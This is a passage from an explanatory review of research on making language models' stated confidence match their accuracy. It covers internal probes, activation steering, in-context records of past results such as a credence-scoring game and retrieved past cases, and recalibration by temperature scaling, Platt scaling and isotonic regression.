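| Questions about named entities | 27% | 0.529 → 0.014 |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 44% | 0.436 → 0.078 |
| Obscure facts | 7% | 0.661 → 0.075 |

Discrimination also improved, with the AUROC rising from 0.812 to 0.913 on the entity questions and from 0.705 to 0.826 on the search questions. The probe mostly identified questions on which the model tends to fail, and was much weaker at comparing different answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

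### Steering the stated number

A probe produces its estimate outside the model, so the model may still write "95%" when the probe's estimate is different. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used a probe to change the confidence the model writes.

Their probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question to predict how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the prediction and the actual share of correct answers was 0.80. To look for the pattern of activity that goes with stating high confidence, they also asked the model to rate its confidence on the same questions under 11 instructions, ranging from very cautious to very bold. For each question, they took the average hidden state when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%.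 They averaged these differences over many questions to get a vector v, a direction in which hidden states move as stated confidence rises.

Adding a multiple of v to the hidden state while the model writes its rating moves the rating up or down:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Miao and Ungar tried values of α from −2 to 2 on practice questions and recorded the average rating each one produced. For a new question, the probe supplies a target, say 40%, and software looks up the α that usually produces a rating of 40%. The model then rates its confidence 50 times with that adjustment, and the average is the final rating.

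On competition mathematics, steering cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but these figures give reductions of about 4-fold, 11-fold and 3-fold. They tested calibration only on mathematics. Steering along a direction found on mathematics also changed confidence ratings on other subjects, but calibrating those ratings would still require the right target confidence levels.

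The improvement comes from the probe, since steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate. An operator who only needs an accurate figure for users could display that estimate directly and skip the 50 extra replies. Steering would be more useful if it helped an agent make better decisions during a task, but the method collects the confidence rating in a separate request. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that was solving the problem and rating its confidence in the same reply, its accuracy fell.

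Their measurements may explain why stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the model's hidden state, the direction that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The hidden state could therefore shift toward "likely wrong" with almost no effect on the confidence the model states. When the model solved and rated a problem in the same reply, related measures of the two directions were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

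### Whether models have private knowledge of their own correctness

Miao and Ungar conclude that models contain the information needed for honest confidence but fail to express it. But a probe can predict a model's mistakes without detecting any information specific to that model. If every model tends to get questions about minor medieval treaties wrong, a probe only has to detect the topic, which it could do equally well from another model's hidden states.

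Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to separate public information, which any capable model can extract from the question, from private information about the model that will answer it. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they fitted one probe to its own hidden states and others to the hidden states of the other models processing the same questions. All the probes predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. Any private information should give the probe fitted to that model's own hidden states an advantage.

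On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states showed little advantage over probes on other models' hidden states in predicting its correctness. This matches earlier findings that other models can predict a model's correctness about as well as it can itself. Gemma's own probe did have a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' mistakes, so they may represent questions better.

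Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models made private information hard to detect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so private information about whether Gemma will succeed usually also predicts whether Llama will. To remove this overlap, the team scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

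On those questions, each model's own probe beat the outside probes on all three factual sets but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem seems to depend on its structure, which other models can also represent.

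Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage, about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger model for comparison, the three original models' own probes led by only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the probes' AUROC on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57, so even a model's own hidden states were little help in predicting which of the two models would be right.

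The selection of questions also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A signal in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will answer correctly is misleading about Llama, because Llama fails every question in the set that Gemma gets right. Some of the gap may therefore come from Gemma's private information rather than Llama's. That would still be evidence that models have private information, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

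To estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the topic, they also removed everything from the questions except names and nouns, then fitted new probes to the resulting hidden states. On the three factual sets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On grade-school mathematics problems, they did no better than guessing, since words like "savings account" don't indicate how hard the arithmetic is.

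A probe may also do no better than software that reads the model's visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used the first 48 tokens of the reply, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But across questions, it did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

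### What calibration training reveals

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately changes its weights, but it can show whether the model already had a useful internal signal. If it did, very small changes to the weights should be enough.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward that combines accuracy with the Brier score. With the outcome z (1 or 0) and the stated confidence c, the reward is

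$$r = z - (z - c)^2$$

Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The overall arrangement of the model's hidden states stayed almost the same in every layer, and its token probabilities changed mainly at the digits of the confidence figure. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had and improved how the model converts it into a stated number. The evidence is indirect, because a measure of overall similarity could miss an important change in a few directions.

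Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence figures in a model's own replies with their probe's estimates, then trained the model's base version on the edited replies. On the three sets of factual questions outside the training data, the ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on each question's actual share of correct answers, a more accurate target, reduced it only to 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates were easier to learn because they came from information already in the hidden states, whereas the actual shares varied partly in ways the hidden states didn't reflect, which the model could only memorize.

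In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open models, each with a probe attached, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence.

The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one option over the others. On medical topics that were not in its training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test problems resembled the training problems, the correlation between confidence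 and accuracy was 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

Consistency can be used to judge a model's confidence on any question, even where its past accuracy doesn't help because the subject is new. Repeated sampling measures much the same thing as consistency but requires several replies. On an unfamiliar subject, an internal signal may therefore give mostly the same information as sampling, with less computation, and miss the same errors.

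### Where probes stop working

Most users of commercial models cannot build a probe, because the companies that run them provide text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. The developer and anyone who runs an open model can build one, but each model needs its own.

The operator also needs labeled questions from the right subject. Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors carried over only between tasks that call on similar skills. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, which say little about how a detector will perform on a model's own writing. Yang and colleagues fitted probes for Qwen3-8B on one set of questions and tested them on others:

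| Brier score on: | Trivia | Obscure facts | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on trivia | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 |
| Probe fitted on obscure facts | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 |
| Probe fitted on school mathematics | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| Probe fitted on competition mathematics | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Stated confidence, no fitting | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.098 |

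Probes carried over fairly well from one kind of mathematics to the other, and from trivia to obscure facts. In other cases, they could be much worse than the model's stated confidence. For example, Qwen3-8B gets 83% of the competition problems right but 3% of the obscure facts, and the probe fitted on competition problems gave very high confidence to its answers about obscure facts. In tests by Xi and colleagues, a probe fitted on trivia still ranked answers usefully on competition mathematics, but its probabilities were wrong. Correcting them would take labeled problems from the new subject.

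More labels may not help with errors that look like correct recall. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence in it was still 67%. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, arguing that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not it is true. Answers invented without such knowledge had distinctive hidden states and were easy to detect, but standard detectors failed on false answers that drew on learned associations, whose hidden states were much like those of true answers. A firmly learned error, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, would probably look much the same inside the model as a correct fact.

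## Putting past results into the model's context

A probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, and building one requires access to the model's hidden states. Anyone with marked answers can instead show them to the model as text, which is simpler. Of the methods that don't change the model's weights, this is the closest to how weather forecasters learn from their own record.

### How text about the past changes a new answer

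A language model computes the probability of each token from everything in its context. Suppose software puts a record R of earlier results in front of a question. When the model states its confidence in an answer, the probability that it writes "70%" changes from

$$p_\theta(\text{"70\%"} \mid \text{question, answer}) \quad\text{to}\quad p_\theta(\text{"70\%"} \mid R,\ \text{question, answer})$$

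Adding past results to a model's context leaves its weights, θ, unchanged. But the same question produces different hidden states when it follows a list of failures, because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. Researchers call this in-context learning.

How much a model could learn this way depends on what the text contains:

| In the context | Kind of feedback | What a careful reader could infer |
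|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier answers, without results | None | How difficult the questions seemed |
| "Your last submission failed" | Outcome feedback | A rough success rate, after enough results |
| "You were 83% confident on average and 65% right" | Performance feedback | How far to lower confidence in general |
| Marked answers to similar questions | Close to environmental feedback | Which kinds of questions the model gets wrong |

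Most experiments combine several of these, which makes it hard to say which one had the effect.

### Doing the task without learning the results

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and chatbots judge their own performance better after doing a task. Participants answered three to five practice questions, saw the correct answers and predicted their score on a main round of 20 to 30 questions. They then answered those questions without learning the results and estimated their score again.

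Two of the tests were two-option quizzes, one about popular culture and one about life at an unnamed university. For each quiz, 110 people took part and each chatbot took the quiz 100 times. The table gives the average number of right answers and the average estimates.

| | Popular culture (22 questions): right | Estimate, before → after | University (30 questions): right | Estimate, before → after |
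|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 → 9.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 → 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 → 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 → 22.9 |
| Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 → 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 → 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 → 15.1 | 19.3 | 18.9 → 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 → 13.7 | 14.1 | 18.0 → 17.5 |

In a third test, people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. Gemini predicted that it would recognize ten, recognized about one, and estimated after the round that it had recognized 14.

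Cash and colleagues conclude that people gain insight from performing a task, perhaps from how easy or hard the answering felt, and that most models do not. Part of the difference may simply be the direction in which the estimates moved. People's average estimate fell in all three tests, while ChatGPT's, Gemini's and Sonnet's rose in every test they took, and only Haiku's fell. Sonnet had underestimated its score on the popular-culture quiz, so raising its estimate made it more accurate, but a similar rise on the university quiz took it past its true score. Lower estimates made people more accurate on the sketches, but on the popular-culture quiz they left people expecting a score below the 11 they would get by pure guessing.

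A coding agent gets more feedback than someone taking a quiz, since it can run its code and read the error messages. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 reported bugs to fix in existing software. Each model could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each one it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

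All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. For four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), AUROC was significantly higher after the work was finished than after the first command. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, but then it slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail as well. Several Sonnet models were much better at distinguishing solved tasks from failed ones when they had to judge the work they had just submitted.

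Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better than the others, but they did about as well or worse. Training aimed at this problem can help, although it changes the model's weights. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains agents on the eventual outcomes of their tasks, and reports that it makes a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure.

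### Winning and losing money on coding jobs

Barkan and colleagues also tested what happens when models do learn their results. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models expected to solve more than they did, although most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks apart, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

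The team then picked out 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and turned them into paid jobs. A model received nine job offers in a row. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable jobs, and each model went through all of them, so exactly half the jobs at every position were solvable. For each job, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and gained $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, decisions, programs and results all stayed in the context. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the team had built the lists and received slightly altered ones.)

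Eight earlier jobs are enough to reveal severe overconfidence. Someone with a true 90% chance of success on each job would fail four or more out of eight only about 0.5% of the time. Yet after repeated failures, every model's average stated chance of success on the ninth job was above 50%. GPT-4.1's average hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average fell somewhat, and by the fifth job it was accepting about half of the offers, as a perfect forecaster would. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

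These models earned more with little or no improvement in AUROC. The arithmetic of the game explains how. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable jobs and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per job is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

Accepting everything earns nothing, because a and b are both 1. If a model accepts 95% of the solvable jobs and 85% of the unsolvable ones, it makes a profit of 5 cents per job. If it accepts 65% and 35% instead, it makes 15 cents. It can make this change by requiring more confidence before it accepts a job, without changing how it ranks the jobs.

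A small drop in stated confidence was enough to make some models much more selective. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's decisions nearly always followed a cutoff on its own stated confidence, which could depend on how much money it had. At the cutoff p, accepting and declining are equally attractive. If u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars, then

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

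A model that maximizes average profit would have a cutoff of 50%. One that gives more weight to losing a dollar than to gaining one has a higher cutoff, and the team found this risk aversion in every model. Many stated chances were apparently only a little above the cutoff, so lowering them slightly turned many acceptances into refusals.

The cutoffs may instead come from the instructions, which told models to decline any job they were not confident about. This would raise a cutoff even without any dislike of risk. A model might also treat its own "80%" as less than 80% when deciding. Its decisions would then be better calibrated than the figures it writes, which matters for agents because the decisions are what cost money.

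The instructions also said that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so the models may have responded to this general warning as much as to their individual results. A record with false results could have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the job privately before stating its chances of success. Larger models tended to learn more from their results, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than all the Sonnet models.

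### A scored record of confidence

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, used a record that deals with confidence more directly. They adapted the Credence Calibration Game, which Andrew Critch released in 2015 and in which players earn points for stating how sure they are. The model answers 50 questions from TruthfulQA, each with four options, and states a confidence c between 25% and 99%. It then receives a score:

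$$s_{\text{right}}(c) = \log_2(4c) \qquad s_{\text{wrong}}(c) = \log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

The software multiplies these by 30 to make them easier to read. A confidence of 25%, which is right for a pure guess, scores zero either way. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score before multiplying is

$$E(c) = q\log_2(4c) + (1-q)\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}$$

Its slope is proportional to q/c − (1−q)/(1−c). This is positive when c is below q and negative when c is above it, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. For a player who is right 65% of the time, the displayed points work out as follows:

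| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | −10 | +9.8 |
| 65% | +41 | −33 | +15.3 |
| 90% | +55 | −87 | +5.5 |
| 99% | +60 | −187 | −26.7 |

Apart from constants, this is the same logarithmic penalty that makes base models well calibrated in training. Here, though, the score changes no weights. It only becomes part of a text that the software saves and later places before each new question. One such record, from Llama-3.1-8B, begins like this:

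| Round | Answer | Correct | Score | Accuracy so far | Average confidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 80% | A | −57 | 0% | 80% | Overconfident |
| 2 | A, 85% | A | +53 | 50% | 82.5% | Overconfident |
| 3 | A, 40% | A | +20 | 66.7% | 68.3% | Well calibrated |

Over the 50 rounds, Llama was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. The record contains the outcome of every question and a running summary of performance. The prompt also includes an instruction to adjust if the model's confidence has been too high or too low.

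Fang and colleagues tested the record on four models with three sets of questions: trivia, school mathematics and a broad academic exam with ten options per question. They also asked the models to reason step by step. The averages were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
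| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in ECE, from 0.311 to 0.130, but most of that comes from reasoning. Reasoning alone raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and lowered ECE by 14.5, as one would expect if the models had stayed about as confident as before but got more questions right. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 13% to 85%, which nearly justified confidence that had been far too high.

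Adding the record to the reasoning gives a better idea of the record's own effect, because accuracy then stays about the same. These are averages over the four models:

| Adding the record to reasoning | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.172 → 0.118 | 0.737 → 0.701 |
| Academic exam | 0.271 → 0.236 | 0.713 → 0.700 |
| School mathematics | 0.057 → 0.036 | 0.626 → 0.632 |

ECE improved on all three sets. AUROC fell on trivia for every model, and on the exam for two of the four. The record brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy on average, but made it slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

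Without step-by-step reasoning, the record raised average AUROC a little, but the effect differed by model. AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.606 for Llama and from 0.558 to 0.651 for Gemma 3 27B, whose confidence had been barely informative. It fell from 0.720 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.721 to 0.692 for gpt-oss-20b. Perhaps Llama and Gemma had been giving nearly the same high confidence to every answer, and the record led them to use more of the scale.

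The scoring rule itself seems to matter little. For comparison, the team used a rule that awards c − 0.25 points for a right answer and takes away the same amount for a wrong one. They call it strictly proper, but its expected score is

$$(2q-1)(c-0.25)$$

which is a straight line in c. A player who is right 65% of the time would do best by always claiming the maximum of 99%. Records made with this rule nevertheless worked almost as well, with an average ECE only about 0.01 higher. A model trying to earn points should have become more overconfident. More likely, the models responded to the right and wrong marks, the summary of their performance and the request to adjust.

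The length of the record made little difference either. With Llama and Gemma, 10 rounds gave about the same ECE as 50 in most cases, but the results with 10 varied more from run to run. Chance could explain the extra variation. If a player is right 65% of the time, their accuracy over 10 questions typically differs from that rate by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 over 50 questions. For Llama on the academic exam, 100 rounds gave a worse ECE than 50 (0.382 against 0.329), perhaps because so much text made the useful part harder to pick out. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers also made nearly all their progress right after their first round of feedback.

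Because TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, a model is likely to do worse in the game than it predicts, as people did on the practice questions from Arkes and colleagues. For most of the models and question sets, calibration required lower confidence. But gpt-oss-20b was already well calibrated on school mathematics, where it answered about 94% of questions correctly, and the record on its own raised its ECE from 0.011 to 0.049. A record of failures on trick questions can therefore worsen calibration, just as a flat discount can.

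Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labeled calibration set, but the game requires 50 questions with known answers. An operator who has those questions could also use them to fit a correction formula, and the study did not compare that approach with the game. The record adds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to every question, and with the reasoning included, the method uses three to four times as much computation as a plain request. For o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, the two models that were best calibrated to begin with, asking the model afterward whether its answer was correct did nearly as well (ECEs of 0.092 and 0.147, against 0.087 and 0.139 with the game).

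### Looking up similar past cases

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses past results to suit each question, instead of using the same general record every time. The system stores roughly 10,000 exam questions, each with a model's answer and a mark for whether it was right. It converts each case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content have similar numbers. For a new question and answer, it finds the five closest cases and adds them to the prompt. A model then estimates the probability that the new answer is correct.

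The models that gave these probabilities were judging other models' answers. Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, judged answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B to questions from MMLU:

| Judge and whose answers it judged | ECE, without → with past cases | AUROC, without → with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, judging Llama | 0.161 → 0.103 | 0.833 → 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B, judging Gemma | 0.166 → 0.119 | 0.725 → 0.796 |
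| Qwen3-8B, judging Llama | 0.160 → 0.166 | 0.805 → 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B, judging Gemma | 0.160 → 0.155 | 0.738 → 0.726 |

The larger judge improved in both calibration and discrimination, while the smaller one gained nothing and became slightly worse at discrimination. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before past cases help it. It has to work out what the cases have in common with the new question, and five long answers may also distract it. The judges could reason in words about the past cases before stating a probability, so this reasoning may account for some of the larger judge's gain.

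Past cases could help a judge in at least two ways. If four of the five similar answers are wrong, the question is probably of a kind that Llama often gets wrong. A case marked as right also contains a correct statement, which may bear directly on the new answer. However, the experiment doesn't show that a model gets better at judging *itself* from its own past cases. The result may still apply to self-judgment, because Xiao and colleagues found in separate tests that models judge their own answers no better than other models' answers.

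The method is slow, at about 2.6 seconds per answer, and it leaves a sizable calibration error. When the team instead trained a judge's weights on such cases, the judge did better and used much less computation per answer.

Simply adding a few examples is much less effective. Yang and colleagues, whose probes estimated a model's chance of success before it answered, also gave their models three worked examples from the same set of questions and asked for a stated confidence:

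| Brier score, without → with three examples | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 → 0.280 | 0.044 → 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 → 0.272 | 0.046 → 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 → 0.122 | 0.025 → 0.024 |

All three models did slightly better on mathematics and slightly worse on trivia. A model can learn how to format its reply from three examples, but it can learn almost nothing from them about how often it is right. The examples are also unlikely to cover the same subject as the next trivia question.

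### Comparing the pattern with people

Stone and Opel's art-history students became less overconfident after seeing how they had done, and better at discrimination after a lecture on the subject. An example shows why one might expect the same division in a model. Suppose a model answers 50 chemistry and 50 law questions, always with 90% confidence, and gets 45 of the chemistry questions and 25 of the law questions right. The table shows what would happen if it made perfect use of each kind of record:

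| Context | Confidence, chemistry / law | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 90% / 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "You are right 70% of the time" | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Results from the same subject | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Past results by subject give a model a basis for being more confident on some questions than others, which an overall success rate does not. But five results in a subject are a small sample. A model that answers half of all law questions correctly would still get four or more right in a random set of five about 19% of the time.

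The experiments with general records fit this fairly well. Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer jobs without getting better at choosing between them, and the REHEARSE record lowered ECE while average AUROC fell slightly. Providing similar past cases improved discrimination, at least for the larger judge.

The match is weaker for calibration. The lecture made Stone and Opel's students more overconfident on easy slides, whereas past cases made the larger judge's confidence more accurate. This is probably because the lecture contained no results, while each past case includes a mark, so five cases provide a little outcome feedback as well as information about the subject. Real samples likewise improved both accuracy and calibration in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's handwriting experiment.

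A more basic weakness is that the comparison draws on separate studies with different models, questions and prompts. In one of them, the model was judging someone else's work. A proper test would follow Stone and Opel's design and give the same model an overall summary in one condition, subject information without results in another, and nothing in a third.

### Keeping results from one conversation to the next

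A saved record can be reused after the conversation that produced it ends. In REHEARSE, the model plays the game once, and the same saved text then precedes each of 500 separate questions. The store of past cases is also reused, but the software selects only a few entries each time. Both experiments used a fixed collection. The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested kept adding to its notes, but the researchers did not measure its confidence.

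A record of past results takes more compute to process as it grows, and it may work less well. Looking up a few similar cases or replacing the full list with a summary keeps the prompt short.

The record can also change the calibration it measures. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and seeing the record lowers its stated confidence to 70%. The newer entries will then show good calibration. If the software keeps only recent entries, or summarizes them as "well calibrated", the model may return to 90% because its context no longer shows that it was overconfident. To prevent this, the operator could store the confidence the model gives without the record in its context, which requires an extra request.

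The stored results also have to come from the model that uses them. Notes about how to do a task can help a different model, as Tablan and colleagues found, but a record of one model's bias may mislead another. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite severely overconfident, so a record from Flash-Lite would make Opus more underconfident. An operator who upgrades to a new model should therefore collect new results. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a record, as the larger Qwen3 did.

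Finally, the results that reach the store may be a biased sample. In the contract experiment, a model received a job's outcome only if it accepted the job. An overconfident model accepts too many jobs and gets corrective results when it fails some of them, but a model that has become too cautious gets no results from the jobs it wrongly declines. The operator can address this by having the model attempt a random selection of the jobs it would decline, preferably in a test setting where failures do little harm.

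## Correcting stated confidence with a formula fitted to past outcomes

An operator who has a record of marked answers doesn't have to show it to the model. Ordinary software can use the same record to correct each confidence figure after the model has written it. This is recalibration, and it takes three steps:

1. Collect answers with their stated confidences, and mark each answer right or wrong.
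2. Fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were right.
3. Run each new confidence through the curve and show the user the result.

Applying the curve happens outside the model and takes almost no computation. Most of the work is marking the answers and choosing what shapes the curve may take. A flexible curve can correct more kinds of error, but fitting it takes more marked answers.

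### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Two of the three usual methods work on log-odds. At 90% confidence the odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. In general,

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where logit turns a confidence c into log-odds and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower confidences have negative log-odds.

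Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every figure toward 50%, and one below 1 moves every figure away from it. In the 100-answer example, the model was right on 45 of 60 answers at 90% confidence and on 20 of 40 at 60%. A temperature of 2 is close to the best choice. It takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 75%, which matches the share of those answers that were right. But it only lowers 60% to 55%, and half of those answers were right. A very high temperature would bring that figure closer to 50%, but it would also lower the 90% figure to nearly 50%.

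Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, adds an intercept. It puts a straight line through the log-odds, with slope a and intercept b:

$$c' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

The example needs 90% to become 75% and 60% to become 50%, which gives two equations:

$$a = \frac{\ln 3 - 0}{\ln 9 - \ln 1.5} \approx 0.61 \qquad b = -0.61 \times \ln 1.5 \approx -0.25$$

The same line can also correct confidence levels the model has not yet stated. It would change 80% to 65% and 99% to 93%, but those corrections are right only if the relationship is still a straight line at those levels.

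Isotonic regression has no such formula. It looks for the curve f that best fits the outcomes z (1 for right, 0 for wrong), subject only to the rule that the curve never falls:

$$\min_{f\ \text{never falling}} \sum_i \big(z_i - f(c_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence equally often, and its answers at those levels are right 50%, 65%, 55% and 85% of the time. In isotonic regression, the corrected confidence can't fall as the stated confidence rises. Accuracy drops from 65% to 55% between the 70% and 80% groups, so the method merges them and assigns both their average accuracy, 60%. The corrected values are 50%, 60%, 60% and 85%.

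| Method | Numbers to fit | 90% and 60% become | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 75% and 55% | Cannot move a figure across 50% |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 75% and 50% | Assumes a straight line in log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one per distinct confidence | 75% and 50% | Follows chance variation when answers are few |

Fitting either of the first two methods means choosing the numbers that give the lowest average logarithmic penalty on the marked answers. A hundred answers are enough to show that the example model is overconfident, but too few to estimate the shape of the curve precisely. The slope of 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.24, so a slope of 1 with a lower intercept would also be plausible. With 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.08.

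Stated confidences of exactly 0% or 100% cause problems because their log-odds are infinite. Software can replace them with slightly less extreme figures, such as 0.5% and 99.5%. Another version of Platt scaling applies the straight-line formula to the confidence itself instead of its log-odds. This avoids the problem but limits the range of corrected confidences. Fitted to the example, this version would lower even a stated confidence of 100% to 81%.

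### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing, meaning that a higher figure going in always gives a higher figure coming out. For any right answer and any wrong one,

$$c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}} \iff f(c_{\text{right}}) > f(c_{\text{wrong}})$$

and two equal figures stay equal. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so in the 100-answer example it stays at 0.63. Fitting would produce a negative slope, which reverses the order, only if the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

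Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by merging neighboring confidence figures into ties. Temperature scaling can also change it on multiple-choice questions, where software usually divides the model's raw score for each option by the temperature, T, and then converts the results to probabilities that add up to 100%. The adjusted confidence in the first choice therefore depends on the scores of all the options. At a temperature of 2, a first choice at 60% with one rival at 40% falls to 55%, while a first choice at 62% with three equal rivals falls to 42%, which reverses the ranking of the two questions.

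A correction can improve decisions even when it doesn't change how forecasts are ranked. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that events on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket would happen. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't. Platt scaling left Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC at 0.723, but it moved some forecasts across 50%, raising the share on the correct side from 79.9% to 82.7%.

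### Results on scientific evidence and cancer trials

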